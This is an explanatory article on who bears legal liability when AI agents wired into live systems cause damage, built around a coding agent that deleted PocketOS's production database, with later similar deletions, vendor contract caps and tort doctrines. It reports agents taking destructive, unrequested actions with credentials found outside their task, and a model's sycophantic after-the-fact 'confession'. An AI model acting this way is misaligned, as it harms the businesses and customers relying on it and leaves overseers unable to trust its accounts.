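# Who is responsible when a customer connects an AI chatbot to sensitive systems: vendor liability, deployer liability and the allocation of risk

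## Who is involved when a chatbot is connected to a company's systems, and what can go wrong

Liability for AI agents concerns who pays when an AI system does damage while working for an organisation, for example by erasing a database or paying the wrong person. An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions through software tools as well as produce text. Companies now connect these agents to sensitive systems, where a wrong action does serious damage, such as live databases, payment accounts, health records and password stores. Often neither the company nor its suppliers have checked how the agent behaves with that particular access.

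An AI agent may move money, negotiate terms and enter into transactions without a person's involvement, but nobody can hold it legally responsible under existing US law (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). Any claim therefore goes to a company, usually one of several involved, and few legal rules deal with the situation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts said that US law might not cover agents that go rogue. Congress was still drafting bills. For now, these claims are handled under contract law and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as carelessness, both of which are much older than the technology.

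### How a model comes to act on a system

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or cancel a booking. When a clerk at a car rental firm asks an assistant to cancel a booking, the product around the model sends it the clerk's request, the product maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), and a list of tools with a description of each. The model responds with text in a fixed format that contains the name of the cancellation tool and the booking number. Ordinary code in the product reads that text, runs the tool, and passes the result back to the model as more text. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the clerk. Whether the product waits for a person's approval before running the tool depends on how its maker built it and on the settings the customer chose.

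A tool, or connector, is the code that carries the request to another system, usually through that system's API (application programming interface), the set of commands it accepts from other programs. Some tools are narrow and can only look up bookings, for example. Coding agents tend to have a very broad tool, a command line, which lets them run nearly anything the user could run. An agent with a command line can read the files on the machine and use what is in them.

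The tool identifies itself to the other system with a credential, such as a password, a key or an API token. A token is a short string of characters that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* calls a "digital key". Most systems treat whoever presents the token as its rightful holder. They also attach permissions to each token, and these can differ greatly between tokens that look alike. One token may allow its holder to read a list of web addresses, while another allows its holder to erase everything in the account.

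Much of the later argument depends on the difference between instructions and permissions. An instruction in the system prompt that forbids deletions makes the model less likely to output a deletion command. If the token carries no permission to delete, the command fails even if the model outputs it.

### Who controls what

Four parties recur in these cases. The provider develops the model and supplies it to others. It controls training and testing before release, and it can learn of misbehaviour from many customers at once, but it normally cannot see a particular customer's files, tokens or backups. An integrator builds a product or workflow on someone else's model and sells or installs it. The integrator controls the system prompt, the choice of tools, the approval step and the default settings.

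The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work and decides what the system may access. It knows which database is live and where its access keys are stored. It generally cannot examine the model, and it knows only as much about the product's inner workings as the documentation describes. A third party is a person or business that suffers harm but has no contract with the provider, such as the deployer's own customer. Third parties control nothing in the chain and may not know that an AI agent is part of it.

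"Vendor" broadly means whoever sells the AI product to the customer, whether provider or integrator. A provider that sells its own finished agent is both provider and integrator. Another company, such as a bank, mail service or cloud host, runs the system the agent reaches. That company may not have sold any AI, but it decides what permissions a token can carry and what happens when a deletion command arrives. Even careful readers confuse these roles. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report on the case that follows, described one company's coding tool as another company's product.

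### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small US company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for rental firms, mostly car rental firms. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that its programmers used Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere. Cursor was running Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud infrastructure company. In the terms above, Anthropic was the provider, Anysphere the integrator, PocketOS the deployer and the rental firms the third parties, with Railway as the host. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* calls the arrangement "a pretty typical setup".

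The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X. Railway later confirmed the command, the token on the customer's machine and the immediate deletion. Crane is the only source for the agent's task, its instructions and how it came to delete the data.

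By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the software where programmers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch (a login detail that did not match what the system expected), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line tool. He wrote that he had not known the token could also be used to delete storage.

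The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, with the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, the live one the rental firms depended on. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. Crane wrote that the whole process took nine seconds.

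On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of the database. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up recently were missing from the database, but the payment processor Stripe kept billing them. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

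Railway later recovered the data from off-site disaster backups, which it keeps whether or not a customer asks for them. Reports differ on whether Crane announced the recovery on Sunday or Monday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored everything within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the earlier delay occurred because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the ticket. Chandler's article describes PocketOS as restoring from the three-month-old copy, but later statements from both companies contradict this. The recovery matters for any legal claim because it reduces the loss from three months of business records to a weekend of disruption and the work of repairing it.

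Crane's statements about Railway's response are hard to reconcile. He wrote in his post that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and that Cooper had replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In the later interview with Leib, he praised Cooper for stepping in the moment he found out. A court would want to see the messages and when they were sent.

#### The agent's "confession"

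Most headlines focused on the agent's reply when Crane asked it to explain itself. The reply said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and included the line "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Live Science notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that earlier studies have found agents to be sycophantic. A model asked angrily about broken rules will readily list broken rules, whether or not those rules affected what it did earlier. The product's logs, which record each command and its time, would be far better evidence of the sequence of events.

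The rule quoted in the text forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is the program programmers use to track versions of their code. A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose obviously did. Crane says that the rules the agent cited matched both Cursor's published system prompt and his own project's instructions. If the project's instructions were no broader than the quoted sentence, the written safeguard was already incomplete when the agent started.

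#### Who blamed whom

Crane criticized Cursor by contrasting its marketing with its record. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which would damage a production environment, and the company's advice stresses human approval for privileged operations. Crane listed earlier failures, including a critical bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025. Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane selected these failures as a complainant, and his list does not show how often the safeguards worked.

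Crane thought Railway's failures "arguably worse". Its API deleted a live volume without requiring confirmation, the backups were deleted along with the data, and its tokens carried far too many permissions. Railway was also inviting customers to connect AI agents. On 23 April, the day before the deletion, it had promoted its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Crane criticised Anthropic less. He left "model-level responsibility" for a later piece and used the model's reputation in his own defence, arguing that nobody could tell him he should have bought a better one.

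Cooper replied in a statement to ABC News, describing a "rogue customer AI" that someone had "granted a fully permission API token". Both phrases treat the agent as the customer's responsibility. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, took a softer tone in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explained that the API had always done what an authenticated caller told it to do because automated scripts rely on that. He also conceded that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's web dashboard, but no such period for one made through the API. Railway changed this within days. The change weakens the argument that an API made for programs cannot sensibly require a typed confirmation, since a delay protects the data without one.

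The two companies contradict each other about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", or all-powerful, and that customers had wanted narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and the token-creation flow "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Abdelwahab is probably right that the options were there. But he describes the workspace and project options as limiting *where* a token works, and doesn't say they limit *what* it can do there. If the web domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, as seems likely, a token confined to that service might still have been able to delete its database. So Crane may have been right that tokens had no limits by type of operation, even if the rest of the complaint was wrong.

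Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic about their roles in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Live Science was waiting for an answer from Anthropic.

Many onlookers blamed PocketOS. Several readers who commented under Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) said a company is responsible for its own systems and backups, whatever tools it uses. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss in part to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane rejected that description, writing "Didn't give it access, it found it," as ACS reports. In a reply to another critic, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags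 that turn out not to exist, but conceded that "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Both sides are partly right about access, since nobody handed the token to the agent, but PocketOS ran an agent that could read files on a machine where the token was stored.

Another owner in a similar position drew the opposite conclusion. In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, founder of the training site DataTalks.Club, wrote that he had lost his live database when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran commands in Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. His host, Amazon Web Services, restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev said that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", and he added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. Chandler observes that none of these remedies changed the agent.

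Such losses have continued with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups had saved only part of the data. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) described in *'I broke something'* a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. All four cases involved Claude models, but that means little without a count of how many agents do the same jobs without incident.

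#### Who controlled each link

| Link in the chain | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| The model's tendency to try a deletion as a fix for a login problem | Anthropic, through training and testing |
| The system prompt and the approval step before a command runs | Anysphere; PocketOS could add project rules and choose settings |
| The agent's use of a command line on a working computer | Anysphere supplied the tool; PocketOS chose the computer |
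| The token in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS |
| The breadth of the token's permissions | Railway designed the options; PocketOS created the token |
| Immediate deletion through the API | Railway |
| Backups inside the volume they were meant to protect | Railway designed them; PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere |
| The time it took to restore the data | Railway |

The rental firms do not appear in the right-hand column. Almost any of the other parties could have prevented the weekend's outage alone. The database would have stayed up if the token had not been on the machine, if deletion had been delayed, or if an approval step had worked. Lawyers call each of these failures a "but-for" cause, because the harm would not have happened without it. An event can have many such causes, so causation alone does not determine who should pay. To recover its losses, the injured party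 needs one of a handful of legal claims.

### The legal tools

**Contract.** In a contract claim, one party alleges that another broke a promise to it. This is the main tool that a customer has against a vendor, and its strength depends on what the vendor promised and on terms such as liability caps, which limit what one side can owe the other. PocketOS could base claims on its agreements with Anysphere and Railway. It probably had no agreement with Anthropic for this use, since it reached the model through Cursor, so it would have little basis for a contract claim against the company whose model issued the command. The rental firms could bring contract claims against PocketOS but normally not against the companies whose services it used, because in general only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

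**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. No contract is necessary, so negligence is the natural claim for a third party. A customer can also bring a negligence claim against a vendor, though courts often tell businesses with a contract between them to rely on the contract. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the possibility that reasonable care in the use of AI agents may not remove the risk to third parties. If so, an agent could do harm even though everyone in the chain was careful, and a negligence claim would fail.

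In a strict product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective when the seller sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the defendant was careless. US law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A complaint about an AI agent will usually concern design, and there many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is much of what they would ask in a negligence case. Third parties can bring this claim without a contract. Both they and business customers must persuade the court that software counts as a product, on which US courts have not agreed, and that they suffered injury or damage to property other than the product itself. Many business customers cannot meet the second requirement.

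**Failure to warn.** A product can work exactly as its maker intended and still be defective because the maker did not warn users of a foreseeable risk. Customers and third parties can both bring this claim, in negligence or product liability. They generally have to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Crane's post closely resembles such a claim. He wrote that Railway gave no warning of the token's powers, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known of them. But his complaint concerns a cloud service, and a court might well treat it as a contract matter.

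**Liability for one's agents.** An employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and a principal is bound by what an agent does with the principal's authority. An agent in this sense is a person or a company, so the doctrine does not directly apply to an AI agent. But one can argue by analogy that a firm that uses software to do a clerk's job should answer for it as it would for the clerk. This argument helps third parties with claims against the deployer, but it does little for a customer with a claim against the vendor, because the agent was doing the customer's work. Cooper's phrase "customer AI" draws on the same intuition.

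**Pure economic loss** is lost money or business without injury to a person or damage to property. Tort law often does not compensate it, partly because a single error can cost an unlimited number of people money, and partly because businesses can allocate such risks by contract. This limit defeats many tort claims. The rental firms lost staff hours and perhaps some rentals, nearly all of which was pure economic loss. Courts have differed on whether erasing data is property damage, and the argument that it is became harder to make once Railway had restored the data. The limit does not apply to a person physically injured by an agent's error, for instance through a corrupted medical record.

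The rental firms are therefore left mainly with a contract claim against PocketOS, a small company that would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers. Each supplier could blame someone else. If Crane's account of the task is accurate, the model produced a command to destroy data when nobody had asked for one. The product ran that command despite its advertised guardrails, using a token that the customer had left accessible, and the host erased a live database immediately because its API had no delay. The parties disagree about which of these failings should determine liability, or how the law should divide the loss if several do.

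## What vendor contracts say about who pays

A customer that wants its AI vendor to pay for a loss has to start with the contract between them, which the customer often accepted by clicking a button. The customer has to show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract and that the contract allows recovery for that kind of loss. A liability cap then limits how much it can recover. Vendors write all these terms in their own favour, but the terms vary between vendors, and the differences matter a good deal when an agent deletes a database.

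### What the vendor promises

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its models directly, Anthropic supplies the service "as is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate or error-free. It also disclaims implied warranties, which are promises the law adds to a sale unless the seller excludes them, such as that the product suits the buyer's purpose. A customer whose agent deleted the wrong storage volume would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken a promise about the model's behaviour.

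The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement also has an "as is" clause, but OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that OpenAI kept the same exceptions to its liability cap.

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (now called Grok Build), makes a similar promise in its *Master Services Agreement* that the product will perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation". A customer in PocketOS's position could sue for breach of that promise if the "Destructive Guardrails" failed to do what Cursor's documentation described, though much would depend on whether a court read the description as a commitment. Customers who sign up without a master agreement come under Anysphere's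 *Terms of Service*, which include no warranty that the product will match its documentation.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

Anthropic makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The clause on outputs is written as if someone reads each output before using it, but an agent's command may run before anyone has seen it. The clause probably covers commands too, because a model acts only by producing text and Anthropic defines outputs as the responses its services generate. A customer could still argue that a deletion is an action rather than an output. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, support that argument a little because they mention "Actions" separately. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement*, from another seller of coding agents, avoids the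 problem by including "actions" in its definition of output.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, directly address actions taken by Dots (the company's personal agents) and related features. The user decides what access and authority to give the agents and is "responsible for actions they take". The user must also supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing actions. If an agent made a bad payment, OpenAI could therefore argue that the user was responsible for it and had also failed to supervise the agent.

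Anysphere's product, Cursor, may include a feature that runs the model's code without anyone reviewing it. Under Anysphere's terms, a customer who switches this feature on assumes all the risks of automatic execution, expressly including data loss, and is solely responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring. That matches a deletion like the one at PocketOS almost exactly. But the clause would not apply if the customer had left approvals on and a fault in the product let the command through. Anysphere could then invoke a more general term about the risks of relying on AI suggestions. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that similar wording was added to Cursor's terms in June 2025, ten months before PocketOS lost its data.

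Other vendors have gone further. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of changes to vendor contracts, quotes the clause in *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*. But Splunk, which makes data-monitoring software, appears from PromptArmor's summary to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, which suggests that a vendor can sell agents without disclaiming all liability.

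#### Restrictions on sensitive uses

Several vendors also restrict the uses in which an error would do the most harm. Google forbids customers from using its cloud services for "High Risk Activities", and ConductAtlas reports that Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that its financial tools are for information only. Anthropic's contract includes a separate usage policy, and a customer that breaches it may have to cover Anthropic's losses from resulting claims.

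Anysphere forbids customers from sending it data that has special legal protection, such as health records and payment-card details. An agent can break this rule by accident, because when it opens a file of patient records, the product sends the contents to the model. Under the master agreement, this breach removes the cap on the customer's liability to Anysphere but leaves Anysphere's own cap in place. A company that connects its coding agent to a sensitive system may therefore take on unlimited liability to the vendor.

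### How much the vendor can owe

Nearly all of these contracts cap the vendor's liability at what the customer paid over a set period, usually twelve months. ConductAtlas quotes the version for Google's Gemini API, which lets Google supply the service again instead of paying. It also describes the cap in Google Cloud's terms as twelve months' fees.

Before the cap applies, the contract excludes some types of loss entirely. Lawyers distinguish direct loss, which follows naturally from the breach, from indirect or consequential loss, which depends on the customer's circumstances. The cost of rebuilding a deleted database is arguably direct, while the lost profit on bookings the customer could not take is usually consequential. All the contracts below exclude consequential loss, but they differ on lost data.

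| Contract | Cap | What lifts the cap | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Excluded if the loss is indirect, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | Listed as an example of indirect loss |
| Anysphere, master agreement | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Excluded whether direct or indirect, with no stated exception |
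| Anysphere, online terms | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No stated exception | Excluded if the loss is indirect |

Anthropic's contract lists data among its examples of indirect loss, which leaves a customer a little room to argue that it can still recover the direct cost of restoring lost data. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but the contract provides that neither side counts as the drafter. Anysphere's master agreement leaves no room for that argument, and its exclusion for lost data has no exception, even for gross negligence.

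#### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company has paid $200 a month for a coding agent for over a year when the agent deletes the company's live database. The company loses $250,000: $40,000 for rebuilding the records, $150,000 in revenue, and $60,000 in compensation to its own customers. Suppose the company proves that the vendor breached the contract, and a court treats the rebuilding cost as direct loss and the rest as indirect.

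| Terms | Vendor owes at most | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $2,400 | 0.96% |
| Cap of 6 months' fees | $1,200 | 0.48% |
| Negotiated cap of three times annual fees | $7,200 | 2.9% |
| Negotiated cap of $100,000, indirect loss still excluded | $40,000 | 16% |
| Negotiated cap of $100,000, indirect loss included | $100,000 | 40% |
| Gross negligence, with an exception to both the cap and the exclusions, as at OpenAI | $250,000 | 100% |
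| Gross negligence, with an exception to the cap only, as in Anysphere's master agreement | $0 to $40,000 | 0–16% |

The range in the last row depends on whether rebuilding costs count as "loss of data". A higher cap is also of limited use if the exclusions stay in place.

Liability caps set at multiples of fees mainly help customers who already pay a lot. *The New Due Diligence*, from the contract-rating company TermScout, lists caps of two to three times annual fees for a $500,000 contract and three to five times for contracts of $5 million or more. At $500,000 a year, even the ordinary cap of twelve months' fees would cover the whole loss in the example. But the damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, and an agent on a $200 subscription can have access to a company's only database.

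Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that charges $200 a month does not know whether the customer will connect a test server or its entire business, and covering the worst case would mean charging everyone more. Anysphere states in its online terms that it would not offer the service without these limits.

### What the indemnities cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Anysphere do accept one large risk by promising to cover customers against claims that their AI services infringed someone else's intellectual property. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers both what its models generate and the data Google trained them on, and it publishes a list of the AI services that get this extra protection. The law firm Honigman writes that most AI agreements put indemnities under the twelve-month cap, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere exclude theirs from it. A customer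 could therefore be fully covered for a copyright suit but get only $2,400 for a deleted database.

One likely reason is that copyright risk comes largely from training, which the provider controls and can assess across all its customers, whereas what an agent deletes or pays depends on systems the provider has never seen. Even the copyright cover may be limited for agents, since OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude claims that arise from combining their services or outputs with other companies' products, and agents are meant to connect a model to such products.

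Customers indemnify vendors in return. OpenAI's customers must cover it against third-party claims related to their applications or to "Customer Content", a heading under which the agreement addresses both inputs and outputs. If an integrator builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model and a traveller sues OpenAI over a cancelled trip, OpenAI can require the integrator to cover the claim, and the liability cap does not limit the amount. Anthropic asks less of its customers, who cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its policies, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or breach. PromptArmor reports that Docker requires its customers to defend it against third-party claims over what agents do.

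### How common these terms are

Discussions of AI contracts often cite a finding that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% warrant regulatory compliance. Loring and Sevener (2025) cite it in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*. It comes from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post on Stanford Law School's website that the summary site State of AI dates to March 2025. Mack used data from TermScout, and an author's note elsewhere describes her as the company's chief executive. She refers to thousands of IT agreements but does not say how many were AI contracts or how TermScout selected them. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* says that benchmarks for AI clauses are "still taking shape".

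The 88% is much less striking next to Mack's figure of 81% for software that customers rent over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS). Caps are ordinary in the software business. Mack writes that AI vendors' caps fall below industry norms, but her figures show how many vendors have a cap, not how high the caps are. Loring and Sevener add that vendors often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, but Mack's post contains no such finding, and the vendors compared above use six or twelve months of fees.

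The 17% figure refers to two separate findings in Mack's data. Only 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of SaaS contracts, and 17% committed the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36%. These gaps are better evidence that AI vendors promise less than other software companies. Large vendors may promise more than the sample as a whole. OpenAI and Anysphere (in its master agreement) both give the documentation warranty, and Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its service. All four vendors offer the intellectual-property cover that Mack found at only a third of AI vendors.

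### When the agent acts on someone else's system

A deployer also has contracts with the companies whose systems the agent reaches, such as its bank or cloud host. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* contain a section on AI agents, which the bank defines as software that acts with some autonomy on a person's or organisation's behalf. Anyone who uses or enables an agent on the bank's systems is responsible for the agent's errors, even "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it".

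By accepting these words, the user gives up a defence that agency law would normally provide. If an employee orders something outside their authority, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay, unless it led the seller to believe that the employee had that authority. Under JPMorgan's terms, a user cannot easily argue that the agent went beyond its instructions. For business payments in the United States, though, the clause may change less than it appears to. Under the commercial code's rules on funds transfers, a payment order often binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent that uses the company's own credentials will usually pass that procedure.

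The clause also has limits. JPMorgan states that nothing in the terms reduces its obligations to clients under applicable law, and other agreements between the bank and the user take precedence over the terms. Consumers have statutory rights over unauthorised transfers, though it is unclear how those rights apply when a consumer's own agent sends the money.

JPMorgan also requires agents to answer truthfully when someone asks whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that no language model can do this every time. One wrong answer would put the user in breach.

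Cloud hosts have begun to write similar terms. Vercel told customers that it had updated its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI tools, including those from other companies, act on their accounts. A deployer's AI vendor and its host can therefore both hold it responsible for the same error.

### The "liability gap" and proposals to close it

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position a liability gap. The law firm argues that companies still buy agents under contracts written for passive software that a person controls. Under these contracts, the customer bears the risk of what the agent does, and the standard exclusions remove the vendor's liability for the losses that a faulty agent is likely to cause. One of the firm's examples is a coding agent that deletes a database. The customer may also have to explain the agent's behaviour to a regulator without any right to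 see the vendor's logs. The firm negotiates contracts, so it has an interest in finding gaps in them, but the vendors' own terms support its main points.

For expensive or custom-built systems, Clifford Chance recommends AI-specific warranties, wider indemnities, higher caps and rights to audit the system. Other lawyers give similar advice:

- Business Law Today (2024) recommends vendor warranties on performance, accuracy and compliance with the law.
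- Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) suggests using a statement of work, the document that lists what a supplier must do, to assign duties such as human oversight.
- National Law Review suggests asking for an indemnity against inaccurate outputs. It expects some vendors to refuse, and advises customers to use the refusal to bargain for error detection or human review.

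A more specific clause, a permission warranty, could tie the vendor's liability to the agent's permissions by having the vendor promise that the agent will not act outside the authority the customer has given it. Defining that authority as whatever a credential allows would not have helped PocketOS, because its token technically permitted the deletion. A better warranty would limit the agent to credentials the customer had assigned to it and exclude any others it found.

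The parties could then agree on a higher cap on the vendor's liability for actions outside that authority. The vendor would take on more risk for failures that its product can prevent, and the customer would keep the risk of granting too much access. Such a clause is of little use unless the contract also requires logs of each command, the credential behind it and any approval, because without them neither side could prove whether the agent had exceeded its authority. The parties might also agree on acceptance testing before the system goes live.

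Few small customers can negotiate these terms. Clifford Chance says buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to, and advises companies with weak contracts to restrict what their agents can do.

### When courts set the limits aside

Most of these limits apply only as far as the law permits, and a court may refuse to enforce them on several grounds.

**Gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.** California courts define gross negligence as the lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. OpenAI's contract makes an exception for it, but a customer of Anthropic would have to rely on the law for one. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and a California statute bars parties from contracting out of liability for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme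 court held that the statute also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. The court left businesses free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), it refused to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, but that case concerned a child's death at a summer camp, so a business suing over lost data could not be sure of the same result.

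Texas law governs Anysphere's master agreement, and Texas courts have disagreed about whether parties can waive gross negligence claims in advance. The state's punitive damages statute defines gross negligence narrowly, requiring proof that the defendant actually knew of an extreme risk and went ahead anyway. A customer would need internal messages or bug reports to prove that.

**Unconscionability.** A court can refuse to enforce an extremely one-sided term, but usually only if the bargaining was also unfair. Businesses rarely win on this ground, since judges expect them to read contracts and look elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Under the US commercial code, courts presume that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but they make no such presumption for commercial losses. The code's rules were written for goods, though courts have often applied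 them to software.

**Unfair-terms laws.** The European Union's directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act can also protect businesses, by requiring liability limits in standard terms to be reasonable. It also bars a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. German courts review standard terms between businesses and generally refuse to enforce exclusions of liability for gross negligence. However, Anthropic's contracts with British and European customers specify Irish law, so some of these rules may not apply to disputes between businesses.

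The closest large software case is *Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike*. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued in a Georgia state court, alleging that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update on even one computer. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue, along with part of its fraud claim.

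The court decided only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support its claims. It did not find that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that Delta could recover more than the cap. The ruling does show how a customer might try to get around a cap. An AI customer would often have a weaker case, because a provider that tests a model extensively before release has taken some care, even if it never tested the customer's setup. A customer might have a stronger case against an integrator that kept selling a safeguard it knew was broken.

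The cost of a dispute also deters small customers. Anthropic and OpenAI require arbitration, and Anysphere's master agreement requires customers to sue in one of two Texas counties. Few companies would do either over $2,400. Arbitration is also private, so its outcomes give later customers little guidance.

### People outside the contract

A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it. The rental firms that lost their bookings never accepted Anysphere's terms, so its cap would not limit a tort claim by them. They also could not sue on Anysphere's promise that the product would match its documentation, because the master agreement gives outsiders no rights. They would have to sue in tort, which limits recovery for pure economic loss.

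Loring and Sevener describe *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants sued Workday, an AI vendor that supplied applicant-screening software to their prospective employers. In 2024, a federal judge allowed a discrimination claim to proceed. A liability cap in Workday's contracts with those employers would not limit what the company owed the applicants.

The deployer is also not a party to some of the contracts in the chain. PocketOS, for example, probably had no contract with Anthropic. Anysphere's master agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of its model suppliers, but the agreement's liability cap covers only the two parties and their affiliates. If the deployer sued Anthropic in tort, Anthropic probably could not rely on that cap, though it would still have the defence that the loss was purely economic.

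When an outsider wins a lawsuit, the deployer can end up paying even if the vendor was the one sued, because the vendor may be able to recover the money from the deployer under an indemnity. If the outsider sues the deployer, the contract caps what the deployer can recover from the vendor, and a court may treat the payout as indirect loss, which the contract excludes. A proposed US law, the AI LEAD Act, would ban some limits on AI developers' liability. Until the law changes, a deployer that cannot negotiate better terms has to cover the loss from its own funds or insurance. If it has capped its liability to its own customers, they bear their losses above that cap.

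## The view that the deploying organisation should answer

Vendor contracts already leave most of the loss with the deployer, and many people think the deployer should bear it. In their view, an organisation that deploys an AI agent should answer for what the agent does, much as it answers for its staff, and should not avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the company that made it.

Some people who hold this view mean that the deployer must compensate the injured outsider and may then try to recover the money from its vendor. Others mean that the deployer should bear the loss permanently. The case for making deployers compensate outsiders is much stronger than the case for making them bear the loss permanently, and most of the legal authority concerns only outsiders' claims.

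### The case for deployer responsibility

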